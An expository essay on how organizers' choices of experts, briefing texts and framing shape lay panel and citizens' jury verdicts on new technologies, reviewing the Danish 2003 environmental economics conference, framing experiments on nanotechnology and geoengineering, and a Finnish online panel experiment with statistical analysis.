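# How the choice of experts and briefing materials affects lay panel verdicts on new technologies

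## What lay panels hear and who decides it

A lay panel is a small group of non-specialists who hear evidence on a question, discuss it and report a judgment. Governments, research bodies and foundations have run such panels since the 1970s, on subjects that include gene technology, electronic surveillance and road pricing. Most members know little about the subject when they arrive, and they learn mostly from witnesses and documents that someone else chose. Anyone who wants to rely on a panel's verdict (its vote, joint report or list of recommendations) has reason to ask how much it depends on those choices.

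The two best-known formats differ in how much they leave to the panel. A citizens' jury usually has 12 to 25 members, who hear witnesses on a set question and give recommendations, sometimes by vote. Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center in the United States developed it and, according to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, first used it in 1974, on health care. In a consensus conference, about 10 to 25 lay people question experts over several days and write a joint report. The format comes from the Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish state set up in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies. According to *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005), the Board took an American procedure in which experts assessed medical technologies and put lay citizens at its centre. The Board held its first conference in 1987, and by the early 2000s organizers in sixteen countries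 had held at least fifty. Britain's first national panel, in 1994, had sixteen members, including a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

### One Danish conference, step by step

In May 2003 the Board held a four-day conference on environmental economics, which puts money values on environmental benefits and damage so that officials can weigh them against costs. The Board followed its usual procedure, although the subject was a method of analysis rather than a technology. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, studied the conference by reading its documents, sitting in the audience and interviewing the Board's project coordinator. He had no access to the panel's private discussions, and no record of them exists.

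**Topic and question.** Each year the Board invited suggestions from members of parliament, organizations, businesses and citizens. *The Danish Board of Technology* (Heierbacher) describes how the Board's governors cut well over a hundred suggestions to twenty, read a two-page staff report on each, and chose six or seven. For 2002 they chose six out of 172, including one that asked how to assign value to the environment. The 2003 conference very probably grew out of that suggestion. By then the subject was political. The government had adopted the slogan "more environment for money" and had created an institute, led by the controversial statistician Bjørn Lomborg, that relied largely on cost-benefit analysis. The coordinator told Blok that the Board wanted to avoid a quarrel over cost-benefit analysis, so it asked the panel to examine the method's strengths and weaknesses.

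The steering committee that plans the panel normally has six to eight specialists, who are meant to secure the project's "disciplinary balance". Hendriks writes that in the Danish model the committee oversees the selection of citizens and facilitators, the briefing materials and the list of possible witnesses. Under Health Canada's guidance for organizers, the committee also defines the broad scope of the debate. The committee is the format's main protection against bias, but it also holds most of the power to introduce it.

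The Board sent invitations to a random sample of adults. Its own description, preserved in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, puts the number at 1,000, while Participedia puts it at 2,000. People who wanted to take part wrote back about themselves and their motives. The Board then picked about 14 of them, mixing ages, sexes, occupations, levels of education and regions, and tried to exclude "hidden experts". The panel was varied, but it included only people who had volunteered.

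**Preparatory weekends and briefing materials.** The panel meets for two weekends to read, get acquainted and write the questions for the conference. A science journalist often writes the briefing text, and the planning committee approves it. The 2003 briefing on environmental economics opened with the assumption that the field would become more influential, and a government representative made similar statements later in the same material. In Blok's reading, this made rejecting the field outright look naive. The text also attributed the difficulty of pricing biodiversity to a lack of systematic research, though someone who doubts that biodiversity has a price at all would explain the difficulty differently.

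**Choice of witnesses.** Under the Danish rule, the panel picks its experts from a list that the committee compiles. The 2003 panel heard 19: nine economists (seven of them specialists in environmental economics), three natural scientists, three political scientists, a politician, an environmental sociologist, and representatives of a national ethics council and a nature conservation group. It heard no self-declared ecological economists, although Denmark had several, including one with an international reputation. Ecological economics is a rival school to environmental economics and is more sceptical of pricing nature. The committee may have left ecological economists off its list or the panel may not have picked them, and the omission would count against the organizer only in the first case.

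At the public hearing, experts first answer the panel's written questions. The panel then cross-examines them, the audience may join in, and the panel withdraws to write. The Board says this takes three days, while Hendriks says four. In 2003 the panel had separated scientific questions from those on "ethics and culture", and economists mostly answered the first group and other experts the second. Two witnesses departed from this division. A natural scientist argued for precaution where the dangers are unknown. The sociologist, who had experience with the surveys that economists use to price nature, proposed a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists shrink future costs and benefits, so at zero a harm a century away counts as much as one today. Her proposal drew the economists into an argument that showed how much they disagreed with one another.

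The panel reads its report aloud on the last day. Experts may correct factual errors in it but may not change the panel's views. Blok sums up the 2003 verdict as "yes but". The panel accepted the method as "a useful practical tool", provided that analysts state their uncertainties publicly, other disciplines help to design and check the studies, and economists do not settle the ethical questions. Parts of the sociologist's presentation reappeared almost word for word in the report.

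Blok thinks the assumption built into the briefing text is an important reason for the "yes but". That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. He notes that earlier consensus conferences had ended in much the same way, and the format may lead panels to that result even without such a text. Panel members look for wording that all of them can accept, and conditional approval is easy for fourteen people to agree on. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the model, stresses that agreement comes through deliberation and not through a majority vote. This panel also did not simply follow the government, since it summed up its view as "money isn't everything—our environment is precious". Blok says plainly that nobody knows whether the panel would have judged differently had it heard other kinds of expert.

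### How a citizens' jury differs

A citizens' jury starts from a question, called the charge, that its members did not write. In the procedure that UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, sets out for practitioners, project staff draft the charge after consulting the sponsor, then revise it with an advisory committee of 6 to 15 people. The staff are traditionally separate from the sponsor to prevent any one body from exerting undue influence. Jurors may refuse a question or answer a different one if they explain why in detail.

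According to Participedia, organizers also choose most of the witnesses, though some recent juries let members name people or perspectives they want to hear. Involve's *Consensus conference*, a guide from a British participation charity, lists panel members' greater control over subject matter and witnesses among the strengths of the Danish format. In planning cells, a related German format, the commissioning body and the organizer instead settle the topics and presenters in advance.

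| What someone must decide | Danish consensus conference | Citizens' jury |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Organizer sets the topic; panel writes the questions for the hearing | Staff write the charge with the sponsor and advisers |
| Briefing materials | A writer drafts them; the committee approves them | Staff compile them |
| Witnesses | Panel picks from the committee's list | Organizer usually picks |
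| Verdict | Joint report that all members accept | Consensus or vote |

Panels also need time to notice what is missing from the evidence. The Jefferson Center envisaged juries lasting about four to six days. *Citizens Jury Literature Review* (Bryant and Hall, 2017) cites a survey of 66 juries on health policy, two thirds of which lasted only one or two days. The organizers of a two-day jury on Scottish wind farms found that breaks and introductions left about eight hours for hearing witnesses and deliberating.

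### Framing and agenda-setting

In both formats, then, organizers can shape the verdict when they set the question and the options, when they prepare the briefing materials, and when they decide who may testify.

Agenda-setting means deciding which question the panel answers and which options it may consider. The Board set the agenda in 2003 when it asked about the strengths and weaknesses of environmental economics rather than whether the state should use it at all. Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out more than others, even when every statement is true. A briefing text that opens with the method's growing influence frames the method as something to manage. Witnesses also frame the issue, and the choice of witnesses determines whether some considerations come up at all.

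Even an organizer who tries to be neutral has to make these choices, including how broad to make the charge. Bryant and Hall write that a jury with too broad a charge may produce only general recommendations, while members given too narrow a charge may feel they lack permission to discuss the wider context.

Choosing what a panel hears can reverse its verdict even when everything it hears is true. Suppose a panel must approve or reject a new chemical for treating drinking water, and exactly eight true considerations bear on the decision. Each has a weight, positive if it favours approval and negative if it counts against. The weights are +3, +2, +1, +1, −4, −2, −2 and −1. They add up to −2, so a panel that hears all eight considerations rejects the chemical. If the panel doesn't hear the −4 item, which might be that the chemical slowly corrodes old pipes, the total becomes +2 and the panel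 approves.

No other single omission reverses the verdict. Without one of the −2 items the total is 0, a tie, and without the −1 item it is −1. Leaving out any of the favourable items makes the rejection firmer. A missing item reverses a verdict only if it weighs more than the margin, so close questions are much more vulnerable to a single omission than lopsided ones.

The other two tools can produce the same reversal even when the panel hears all eight items. With framing, the booklet might repeat the +3 benefit so often that panelists count it twice, which raises the total to +1. Or suppose the town could approve the chemical only for districts with new pipes, which would cut the −4 to −1 and leave the other items unchanged. That option also totals +1. A panel that can only vote yes or no on general use will reject the chemical, but it will accept the restricted version if that is an option,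 so the person who writes the list of options has a good deal of influence over the result.

Real panelists do not add up fixed weights, and they have their own knowledge. A plumber on the panel might bring up the pipes unprompted. Members of a Danish panel could write a question about corrosion, but it would help them only if the committee's list included someone who could answer it. The experts' right to correct factual errors would not help, because leaving the pipes out of the report is not a factual error.

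### Learning, dependence and undue influence

When panelists change their minds, the change may reflect learning from evidence, dependence or undue influence. Learning from evidence means that members form or change a view because of what they have heard. This is the purpose of the information phase, when members read, listen and question witnesses. Dependence means that the panel would have reached a different verdict if it had received another, equally defensible selection of evidence. Undue influence is the charge that whoever selected the evidence tilted it towards the verdict they wanted, or neglected balance so badly that informed people on the losing side have a fair complaint.

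In the water example, all seven items the panel heard were true, but its verdict still depended on which items were selected. If the corrosion engineer was missing because of illness on the morning of the hearing, nobody did anything wrong. If the manufacturer paid for the panel and had the engineer removed from the witness list, that was undue influence. An organizer might also suppress the −1 item in the hope of an approval and get a rejection anyway, which is misconduct that did not affect the verdict. Whether a verdict depended on the selection therefore does not show whether anyone acted improperly.

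Questionnaires given before and after a panel cannot distinguish between these, because they record only that opinions moved. Citizens' juries commonly ask members at the end whether they thought the process was biased. This has a similar weakness, because jurors can object to a hostile question or a rude expert but can hardly object to the omission of a fact they have never heard of.

To show that a verdict depends on the choice of witnesses, the same people would have to consider the same question on the same timetable, hear different witnesses, and reach a different verdict. No single panel can provide this comparison, because its members cannot unhear the first witnesses. Researchers have to compare different but similar people instead, ideally assigned to witness lists at random, and they need many panels to do it well. If a population would split evenly after hearing identical evidence,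 and 14 of its members voted independently, the split would be 10 to 4 or wider nearly one time in five by chance alone. A disagreement between two panels that heard different experts is therefore very weak evidence that the experts caused it.

Survey experiments give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a technology, and panel experiments vary the experts or organizers inside deliberating panels. Both can show that a choice of material caused a difference in opinion, but survey respondents don't question witnesses, and an experimental panel usually decides nothing. Studies of real juries, histories of disputed panels and reports on safeguards cover cases where something was at stake. They can show whose arguments members took up and who controlled which experts and materials the panel was given, but not what the same people would have concluded from a different selection.

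## Survey experiments on how a new technology is described

A survey experiment randomly assigns each respondent a description to read, so a difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the descriptions. Researchers have used the method on nanotechnology (making things at the scale of atoms and molecules), genetically modified food and geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming). Most people know little about any of these.

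A technology's name can change what people associate with it. At an American workshop summarized in the National Research Council's *The Science-Information Climate* (2015), William Hallman of Rutgers University described asking people for their first thoughts on hearing different terms for genetically modified organisms. "Agricultural biotechnology", the term that the US Food and Drug Administration prefers, brought up mostly neutral, stereotyped pictures of scientists. "Genetic engineering" and "genetic modification" brought up many more negative thoughts, including "mutant" and "monster". The summary gives no figures, and a first association is not a judgment, but whoever writes a briefing booklet has to choose one of these names.

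*Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005) reports an experiment within a national telephone survey. According to NISENet, a nanoscience education network, the survey reached 1,536 American adults in 2004. Cobb varied how the survey framed nanotechnology and found consistent but small effects on opinion. Specific risks and benefits changed opinions more than general statements about the merits of science. If panels respond the same way, the particular risks and benefits a briefing booklet lists matter more than whether its tone is optimistic or gloomy.

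### Artificial trees and volcanoes

In 2010 the polling company Ipsos MORI ran public discussion groups on geoengineering called *Experiment Earth?*. Participants tended to favour the technologies that seemed natural to them. But the facilitators had repeatedly described machines that absorb carbon dioxide chemically as "artificial trees", and told participants that releasing sulphur particles high in the atmosphere was "no different to a volcano". Support for the machines rose during the discussions. Participants may have already preferred natural solutions, or the facilitators may have suggested which technologies counted as natural.

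Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Like artificial trees?*, tested the effect of natural analogies for geoengineering on 412 British adults. About a quarter said they had heard the word "geoengineering", and fewer than 2 percent claimed to know a fair amount about it. Everyone read a fact sheet that presented geoengineering as one of three responses to climate change and warned of serious side effects. The versions differed only in the last paragraph, which quoted an invented atmospheric scientist, Professor North. In one version he described a technology that "acts like an artificial tree by breathing in carbon dioxide" and a plan to imitate a volcano. In the other he described "a chemical process and large industrial machinery" and a plan to inject reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

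Readers of the natural version supported geoengineering slightly more. The gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average), and the wording explained about 1 percent of the variation in support. Corner and Pidgeon also asked whether geoengineering would help the planet more than hurt it and whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. When they tested all three answers together, the effect of the wording was not statistically significant.

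Respondents' views about nature predicted support far better than the wording did. When Corner and Pidgeon added those views to their statistical model, the share of variation it explained rose from 8 to 43 percent, and the effect of the wording halved and was no longer significant. This could mean that the analogy works by making the technology seem natural, but it could also mean that people who like geoengineering for some other reason are more willing to call it natural.

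No group in the experiment read a fact sheet without either quotation, so the results don't show whether mentioning trees and volcanoes raised support or mentioning machinery lowered it. Corner and Pidgeon say that fewer than a dozen words changed between the versions, but the printed texts differ by a good deal more. The plainer version mentions heavy machinery, injection and hydrogen sulphide, none of which sounds attractive, and Corner and Pidgeon concede that "injection" has connotations. This makes it hard to say which description is neutral, since an organizer could defend either as accurate.

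According to Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, Mahajan and colleagues did not find the same effect when they described the reflection of sunlight as natural or unnatural in a 2019 experiment in the United States. The US experiment was not an exact replication, because it measured support for further research, whereas the British one measured support for geoengineering as a response to climate change.

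Bolsen and colleagues then tried longer and more one-sided texts. They coded 71 American news items from 2014 to 2022 on stratospheric aerosol injection, the technical name for the particle plan, and built their texts from the arguments in them. In October 2022 they surveyed American adults, using quotas to match the population. A control group read a neutral definition with a diagram. A second group also read that the method was safe, cheap and comparable to a volcano, and could reduce severe storms. A third read that it was unproven, risky, open to misuse and likely to distract governments from cutting emissions. A fourth read a more emotional attack, with an allusion to Hansel and Gretel, a warning about "rogue actors" and a suggestion that oil companies backed the idea for profit.

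On a seven-point scale, the favourable text raised support by about a quarter of a point. The critical text, a plain list of objections, lowered it by 1.04 points, and the emotional attack lowered it by 1.17. Five days later, 90 percent of the respondents answered again. Among those who had received no new arguments, the effect of the favourable text had disappeared. Nearly all the effects of the critical text had disappeared too, but its readers were still more likely to think the technology could distract society from a permanent solution. Readers of the emotional attack still supported the technology less than the control group did.

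These effects are several times larger than most others in this literature. Each text combined several arguments, though, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the effects. Riskiness came up in 87 percent of the coded news articles, and the coverage was mostly negative. A booklet that reproduced this coverage would resemble the texts that cut support by a point, even if the organizer's reasonable aim was to reflect the public debate about the technology.

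### Balanced information that divides its readers

The obvious remedy is to give everyone both sides, which Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) tested in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. Polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology liked it better than the many who did not, so some researchers expected support to grow as people learned more. The published version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), calls this the familiarity hypothesis. In the study's own survey, 81 percent of the people who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest.

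The rival hypothesis is cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form beliefs about risk that suit their values. People who value individual initiative and free commerce would be uncomfortable believing that industry is dangerous, because that would justify restricting it, while people who resent commerce as a source of inequality would welcome the same belief. If this is right, the same information should push the two groups in opposite directions.

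In December 2006 the researchers surveyed 1,862 American adults online. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits and a paragraph on risks, in random order. The benefits included stronger and lighter products, food containers that kill bacteria, new medical treatments and cheaper energy. The risks included harm to people who breathe in the particles, damage to the environment and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then chose one of four answers, from "the risks will greatly outweigh the benefits" (scored 1) to "the benefits will greatly outweigh the risks" (scored 4).

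The researchers had also measured respondents' values on two scales. One ran from hierarchy (acceptance of rank and authority) to egalitarianism, and the other from individualism to communitarianism (a preference for collective responsibility). They divided people into four types according to whether they scored above or below average on each. These were the mean answers:

| Group | Definition only | Definition and both sides | Change |
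|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The information did not noticeably change the average opinion, but it separated people who had started close together. Hierarchical individualists began slightly less favourable than egalitarian communitarians and ended 0.24 points more favourable. People who had known little about nanotechnology did not, on average, become more positive, so the familiarity hypothesis failed. The researchers attribute the pattern in the polls largely to individualists, who are more likely to read about nanotechnology and more inclined to approve of it.

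The finding is evidence that balanced information can polarize people, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests. The informed group had about 350 people, so each of the four types had fewer than 90 members on average. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and the contrast between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the loose 10 percent level. The shifts were also small. The midpoint of the scale is 2.5, and egalitarian communitarians still leaned slightly towards benefits after reading about the risks. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) overstate these averages in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* when they write that egalitarians and communitarians in the informed group thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

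Later work by the same team also raises doubt about what counts as "balanced" information. In a further experiment, which Kahan and Rejeski summarize, respondents read balanced information that emphasized one application of nanotechnology or another. When it emphasized consumer goods, individualists saw greater benefits, while egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. When it emphasized monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. The benefits paragraph in the 2006 survey opened with consumer goods, including stain-resistant clothing, sporting goods and skincare products, and mentioned cleaning up the environment only later. Some of the polarization may therefore have come from the choice of examples. Different but equally true examples might have divided people less, or divided them the other way.

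The same experiment showed that the effects of a well-meant frame are hard to predict. Respondents who read about using nanotechnology to remove arsenic from groundwater judged the technology riskier, apparently because the arsenic alarmed them, although the researchers had expected such an application to make it seem safer. A frame meant to appeal to everyone, about firms that profit from cleaning up the environment, did not reduce the polarization.

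In a third experiment, the team attributed arguments for and against nanotechnology to invented policy experts whose values respondents could guess. Respondents tended to adopt the view of the expert who seemed to share their values and reject that of the expert who did not, whichever side each expert took. When respondents saw experts with values like their own on both sides, people with different outlooks moved closer together. Kahan and Rejeski conclude that people use shared values as a shortcut for judging expertise, and that they attend more to the arguments when the shortcut doesn't favor either side.

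A committee that checks its witness list for disciplinary balance, as the Danish one does, could still end up with a businesslike economist in favour of a technology and a campaigning ecologist against it. Panel members might then divide according to which witness they identified with. Adding a businesslike critic and a campaigning supporter would make such a split less likely. Kahan and Rejeski warn against applying their result directly in practice, because their experts were fictional and their setting was artificial.

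### Whether novelty makes people easier to sway

Framing should have large effects on lay panels that consider new technologies, and larger effects than on panels that consider old disputes. Someone who has argued about nuclear power for years can weigh what a booklet emphasizes against other considerations they already know, while someone who has never heard of carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms used to strengthen materials) knows only what the booklet tells them.

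The data only partly support the idea that descriptions sway people more when a technology is new to them. In the 2006 nanotechnology survey, 53 percent of respondents had heard nothing about the subject and another 28 percent only a little, so few had settled opinions. Yet the text didn't change average opinion. The effects were modest in Cobb's study and in the British experiment that used comparisons to trees and volcanoes. Only the one-sided texts on stratospheric aerosols had a large effect. None of these experiments repeated its frames on a familiar technology, which would directly test whether novelty matters.

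People can also react to a technology before they know anything about it. Kahan and Rejeski report that some 80 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet about 90 percent had a view on the balance of its risks and benefits from the outset. Kahan and Rejeski think this view comes from a quick emotional reaction, and that people's values then shape how they read the evidence. If so, people who lack facts about nanotechnology are still influenced by their long-standing attitudes to industry, regulation and interference with nature.

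*Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), by James Druckman and Toby Bolsen, reports experiments on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food. Adding factual evidence to an argument did little to make it more persuasive. Once people had formed a clear initial opinion, they interpreted new facts to fit it. For a panel, this would make the order of the material important, because members would be most open when they received the first booklet or talk and would already lean one way when later witnesses spoke.

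Opinions on unfamiliar subjects also tend to be unstable. In *Informed and uninformed public opinions on CO2 capture and storage technologies in the Netherlands* (2009), Marjolein de Best-Waldhober, Dancker Daamen and André Faaij argue that ordinary surveys on carbon capture and storage mostly collect pseudo-opinions, which shift easily within a single session. The technology traps carbon dioxide from power plants and buries it. They instead used an information-choice questionnaire, which asks respondents to choose among several solutions to a policy problem, in this case how to cut Dutch emissions. Before choosing, respondents read what experts expect each solution to lead to and rate how good or bad those consequences are. After this, most found large-scale use of the options acceptable.

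The questionnaire resembles a very short citizens' jury without the discussion, and like a jury it depends on whoever supplies the information. Experts drew up the list of consequences, so the results show opinion informed by that list. Comparing informed with uninformed respondents shows that information affects choices, but researchers would have to vary the list to learn whether a different one would have led to different choices.

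Novelty may therefore make opinions easy to change and equally easy to change back. That would explain why a critical text on stratospheric aerosols lowered support for them by a full point, and why most of that support returned within five days.

### Competing frames and conversation

Outside the laboratory, people usually hear more than one side and talk to one another. Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) tested both influences using problems that describe the same outcomes as either gains or losses, such as the number of lives a programme would save or the number of deaths it would allow. People usually choose differently depending on the description, but in many cases the effect shrank or disappeared when respondents also saw the opposite description or discussed the problem with people who had read it. Respondents who see both descriptions can recognize that they are logically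 equivalent, but they can't reconcile the claims that a technology is cheap and that it is risky in the same way.

Druckman and Kjersten Nelson's *Framing and Deliberation* (2003) tested framing in a setting closer to ordinary political argument. Participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform either as a question of free speech or as a way to limit special interests. Some then discussed the subject in small groups. The framing effect persisted in groups where everyone had read the same article, but vanished in groups that mixed readers of the two articles.

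Framing effects vanished in some groups after discussion. This is the most encouraging result for lay panels, and defenders of deliberation can fairly cite it. But the members of those groups had read different material, and conversation made no difference in groups whose members had read the same material. Lay panels resemble the latter groups in this respect, because their members read the same booklet and hear the same witnesses. Panelists' varied backgrounds may bring in different experience but do not give anyone a different briefing.

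Differences in outlook might partly make up for this. If individualists and communitarians draw opposite conclusions from the same paragraph, as the nanotechnology experiment suggests, a panel that includes both will argue even when everyone has read the same material. Their arguing helps only with risks that the booklet or a witness has mentioned.

Competing frames do not reliably return people to their original views, either. In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, half of the respondents read in the second survey that top American scientists recommended research on stratospheric aerosols. The recommendation alone did not raise support. Among people who had read the favourable text five days earlier, it raised support for research and for a small test flight. Among people who had read the emotional attack, the lasting drop in support was no longer visible. This suggests that the recommendation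 offset the drop, although Bolsen and colleagues say their design cannot test that explanation directly. They also cite their earlier experiment, in which a text gave both the benefits and the risks of the research, and the negative information cancelled the positive effect of the scientists' support.

If objections carry more weight than benefits, an organizer who gives both sides equal time may leave a panel more sceptical than it was before. It is hard to say whether this is a bias, because people may be right to give more weight to a serious risk than to an equally likely benefit, especially when the technology is hard to reverse.

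### From a ten-minute survey to a four-day panel

Respondents in the 2006 nanotechnology survey answered about fifty questions in roughly ten minutes, so they could have spent only a minute or two on the text. They could not ask what "harmful if breathed in" meant, how much of the material a person would have to inhale, or who had paid for the research. Panel members can ask these questions and hear two experts disagree about the answers. They therefore have a chance to notice slanted wording, but each witness also has far more time to present a frame than a survey text allows.

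In January 2013, a team led by Jason Delborne of North Carolina State University went door to door in Key West, Florida, explained a plan to release genetically engineered mosquitoes against dengue fever, and asked residents what they thought. Sixty percent were in favour, 23 percent opposed and 17 percent neutral. Delborne, who has helped to run consensus conferences, described the survey at the workshop that the National Research Council summarized. He called such figures superficial because they depend on who is at home and what the interviewer tells them, and said that people who deliberate with good information give a different kind of answer. That is plausible, but this small, unpublished study did not include residents who deliberated, so it cannot show how different their answers would have been.

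Survey samples also differ from panels because survey companies use people who regularly answer questionnaires for compensation, while panels consist of volunteers who care enough to give up several days. In the 2006 survey, the estimated chance of already being familiar with nanotechnology was 63 percent for a strongly individualist white man with a doctorate and 10 percent for an African American who was otherwise average. If the people who volunteer for a nanotechnology panel resemble those who have already read about it, the panel will lean towards seeing benefits before reading the booklet.

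A text that has only a small effect in a survey could decide a close vote on a panel. If 14 independent voters are again drawn from an evenly split population, at least eight will be in favour about 40 percent of the time. A text that moved everyone by a fifth of a standard deviation, as the text about trees and volcanoes did, would put about 58 percent of the population in favour and raise the chance of a favourable majority to about 64 percent. Assuming that answers on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the critical text on stratospheric aerosols would leave about 25 percent in favour and cut the chance of a favourable majority to about 1 percent. Real panelists influence one another, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

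The fading of framing effects within five days also gives a panel little protection. The wording of a Danish booklet can shape the questions that the experts must answer, even though its influence may well fade between the preparatory weekends and the conference. The last witnesses speak shortly before the panel withdraws to write its report, so their framing has almost no time to wear off.

Finally, survey respondents choose a position on a scale, while panel members can attach conditions to an approval, as the Danish panel on environmental economics did in 2003. A frame that moves a respondent from "slightly oppose" to "slightly support" might, in a panel, only change which conditions the members write down. The frame might also change which risk the report mentions first without changing the members' average opinion. A survey with a fixed set of answers would not detect either effect.

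## Experiments on experts and organizers inside deliberating panels

Few researchers have varied the experts or the organizers inside a panel while it was meeting. The most direct test of whether the choice of experts matters is *Expert hearings in mini-publics* (Leino, Kulha and colleagues, 2022), which reports on an online panel held in Finland over one weekend in March 2021. The panel discussed the Finnish government's COVID-19 restrictions rather than a technology.

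### Four Finnish experts in two orders

The team wrote to a random sample of 6,000 adults and offered 75 euros for taking part. Of these, 163 volunteered and 70 stayed for both days. Nearly two thirds of them were highly educated, compared with 23 percent of the Finnish population.

The researchers split the 70 participants into two groups of 35 that had no contact with each other. They write that participants "were divided" and do not mention a random draw. On Saturday, group A questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist who studies the social effects of the pandemic. Group B questioned a doctor in charge of one city's response and an epidemiologist. On Sunday the groups swapped experts. Everyone answered the same questions about the restrictions when they signed up in February, at the end of Saturday and at the end of Sunday.

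Each group of 35 worked in five smaller groups of six to eight with a trained facilitator. Participants received no briefing booklet or lectures. After a short video about the two experts, each small group wrote four questions and ranked them. The experts had not seen the questions beforehand, and each had about two minutes to answer. The small groups then discussed the answers. Leino and colleagues predicted that the health experts would make people more supportive of restrictions, that the legal and social experts would make them more critical, and that whichever pair came first would have more influence.

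The choice of experts clearly affected what participants asked. They questioned the lawyer and the sociologist about emergency powers and the side effects of restrictions, and the two health experts about variants, vaccination coverage and routes of infection. Group B asked the health experts whether a possible curfew had a medical and statistical basis, and the next day asked the lawyer and the sociologist whether it would be unfair to people who live alone. The facilitators had told participants to write questions that these experts could answer, which probably explains part of the pattern. In their answers, the lawyer and the sociologist were more critical of strict, mandatory measures, while the health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules.

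The researchers asked participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how acceptable they found five kinds of restriction, including school closures and limits on public events. They added the ratings into an index from 0 to 50, which had a mean of 36.24 and a standard deviation of 11.46 at sign-up. They also asked whether participants agreed with three statements, including that containment should rest on "clear restrictions and orders instead of recommendations".

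| | Group A (legal and social experts first) | Group B (health experts first) |
|---|---|---|
| Support index at sign-up (0 to 50) | 37.45 | 35.03 |
| Change by the end of Saturday | +2.40 | +1.74 |
| Change on Sunday | +0.34 | +0.66 |
| "Clear restrictions and orders" at sign-up (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.43 |
| Change by the end of Saturday | +0.11 | +0.46 |
| Change on Sunday | +0.03 | −0.63 |

Support for restrictions rose in both groups on both days. By the end of Saturday it had risen 0.66 points more in group A, and on Sunday it rose 0.31 points more in group B. Each time, support rose more in the group that had just heard the legal and social experts, which is the opposite of the prediction, but neither difference is statistically significant. The worsening pandemic probably explains part of the overall rise. In a separate survey at about the same time, 131 people who had not taken part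 averaged 38.91 on the index, close to the participants' final average of 38.81.

Only agreement with the statement about clear restrictions and orders changed as predicted. Group B agreed with it more after hearing the health experts and less after hearing the other pair. Leino and colleagues take this as a sign that the health experts swayed group B, but only temporarily.

The result is fragile, though. Group A heard the same four people in the opposite order and hardly moved. On Saturday the two groups' changes differed by 0.35 points, or about 1.3 standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference). On Sunday they differed by 0.66 points, or about 2.3 standard errors, which would count as significant if it were the only test. But the researchers ran eighteen before-and-after tests on the three statements, and about one in twenty such tests comes out significant by chance. An unusually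 high reading in group B on Saturday evening would also by itself produce both the rise and the fall.

### How large an effect the Finnish experiment could have found

Saturday's survey tests the effect of expert selection, because each group had heard only one pair of experts by then. It also more closely matches a real panel, which hears only the witnesses on its list. By Sunday evening both groups had heard all four experts, so the final survey can show only whether the order mattered.

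Finding no significant difference is informative only if the experiment would probably have detected a real one. With 35 people in each group and a standard deviation of 11.46, the standard error of the difference between the two group averages is 11.46 × √(1/35 + 1/35), or about 2.7 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.7 points. One group would have to rate each of the five restrictions about a point and a half higher out of ten, on average. That is two thirds of a standard deviation, while the wording about artificial trees and volcanoes changed opinions by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

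The researchers compared changes in scores rather than final scores, which makes the test more sensitive. People differ a great deal in how strict they want the rules to be, but most of those differences persist from one survey to the next, and subtracting each person's starting score removes them. If scores have variance σ² (the standard deviation squared) in both surveys and the two scores have a correlation of r, the change has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), which is smaller than σ² when r is above one half. The published standard errors for Saturday's changes, 1.26 in group A and 1.51 in group B, imply a correlation of about 0.74. The standard error of the difference between the changes is √(1.26² + 1.51²), or about 2.0 points, and the smallest difference that the experiment would probably have detected falls to 5.5 points.

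Discussion in small groups raises this figure further. The calculation so far treats the 70 participants as independent, but one persuasive person can move a whole group of seven in the same direction. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a statistical method to measure this kind of persuasion within small groups.

The usual correction for clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Leino and colleagues do not report ρ. The standard error would grow by 14 percent if ρ were 0.05 and by 26 percent if it were 0.10. With only ten small groups, the significance test also has to be stricter, which raises the smallest detectable difference from 2.8 to about 3.2 standard errors. Together these corrections bring that difference back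 to between 7 and 8 points.

The data are evidence against a large effect in the predicted direction, but the estimate is imprecise. Even without the correction for small groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of hearing the health experts instead of the other pair runs from about 4.5 points less support for restrictions to 3.2 points more. An effect as large as that of the trees and volcanoes would be 2.3 points on this index, and the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

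The experiment also had only one Saturday hearing per group, with two particular people at each. If the epidemiologist had been unusually cautious, or the lawyer unusually clear, the effect would look the same as a difference between medicine and law. More participants would not have solved this problem. Any general conclusion about health experts would need several hearings with different health experts.

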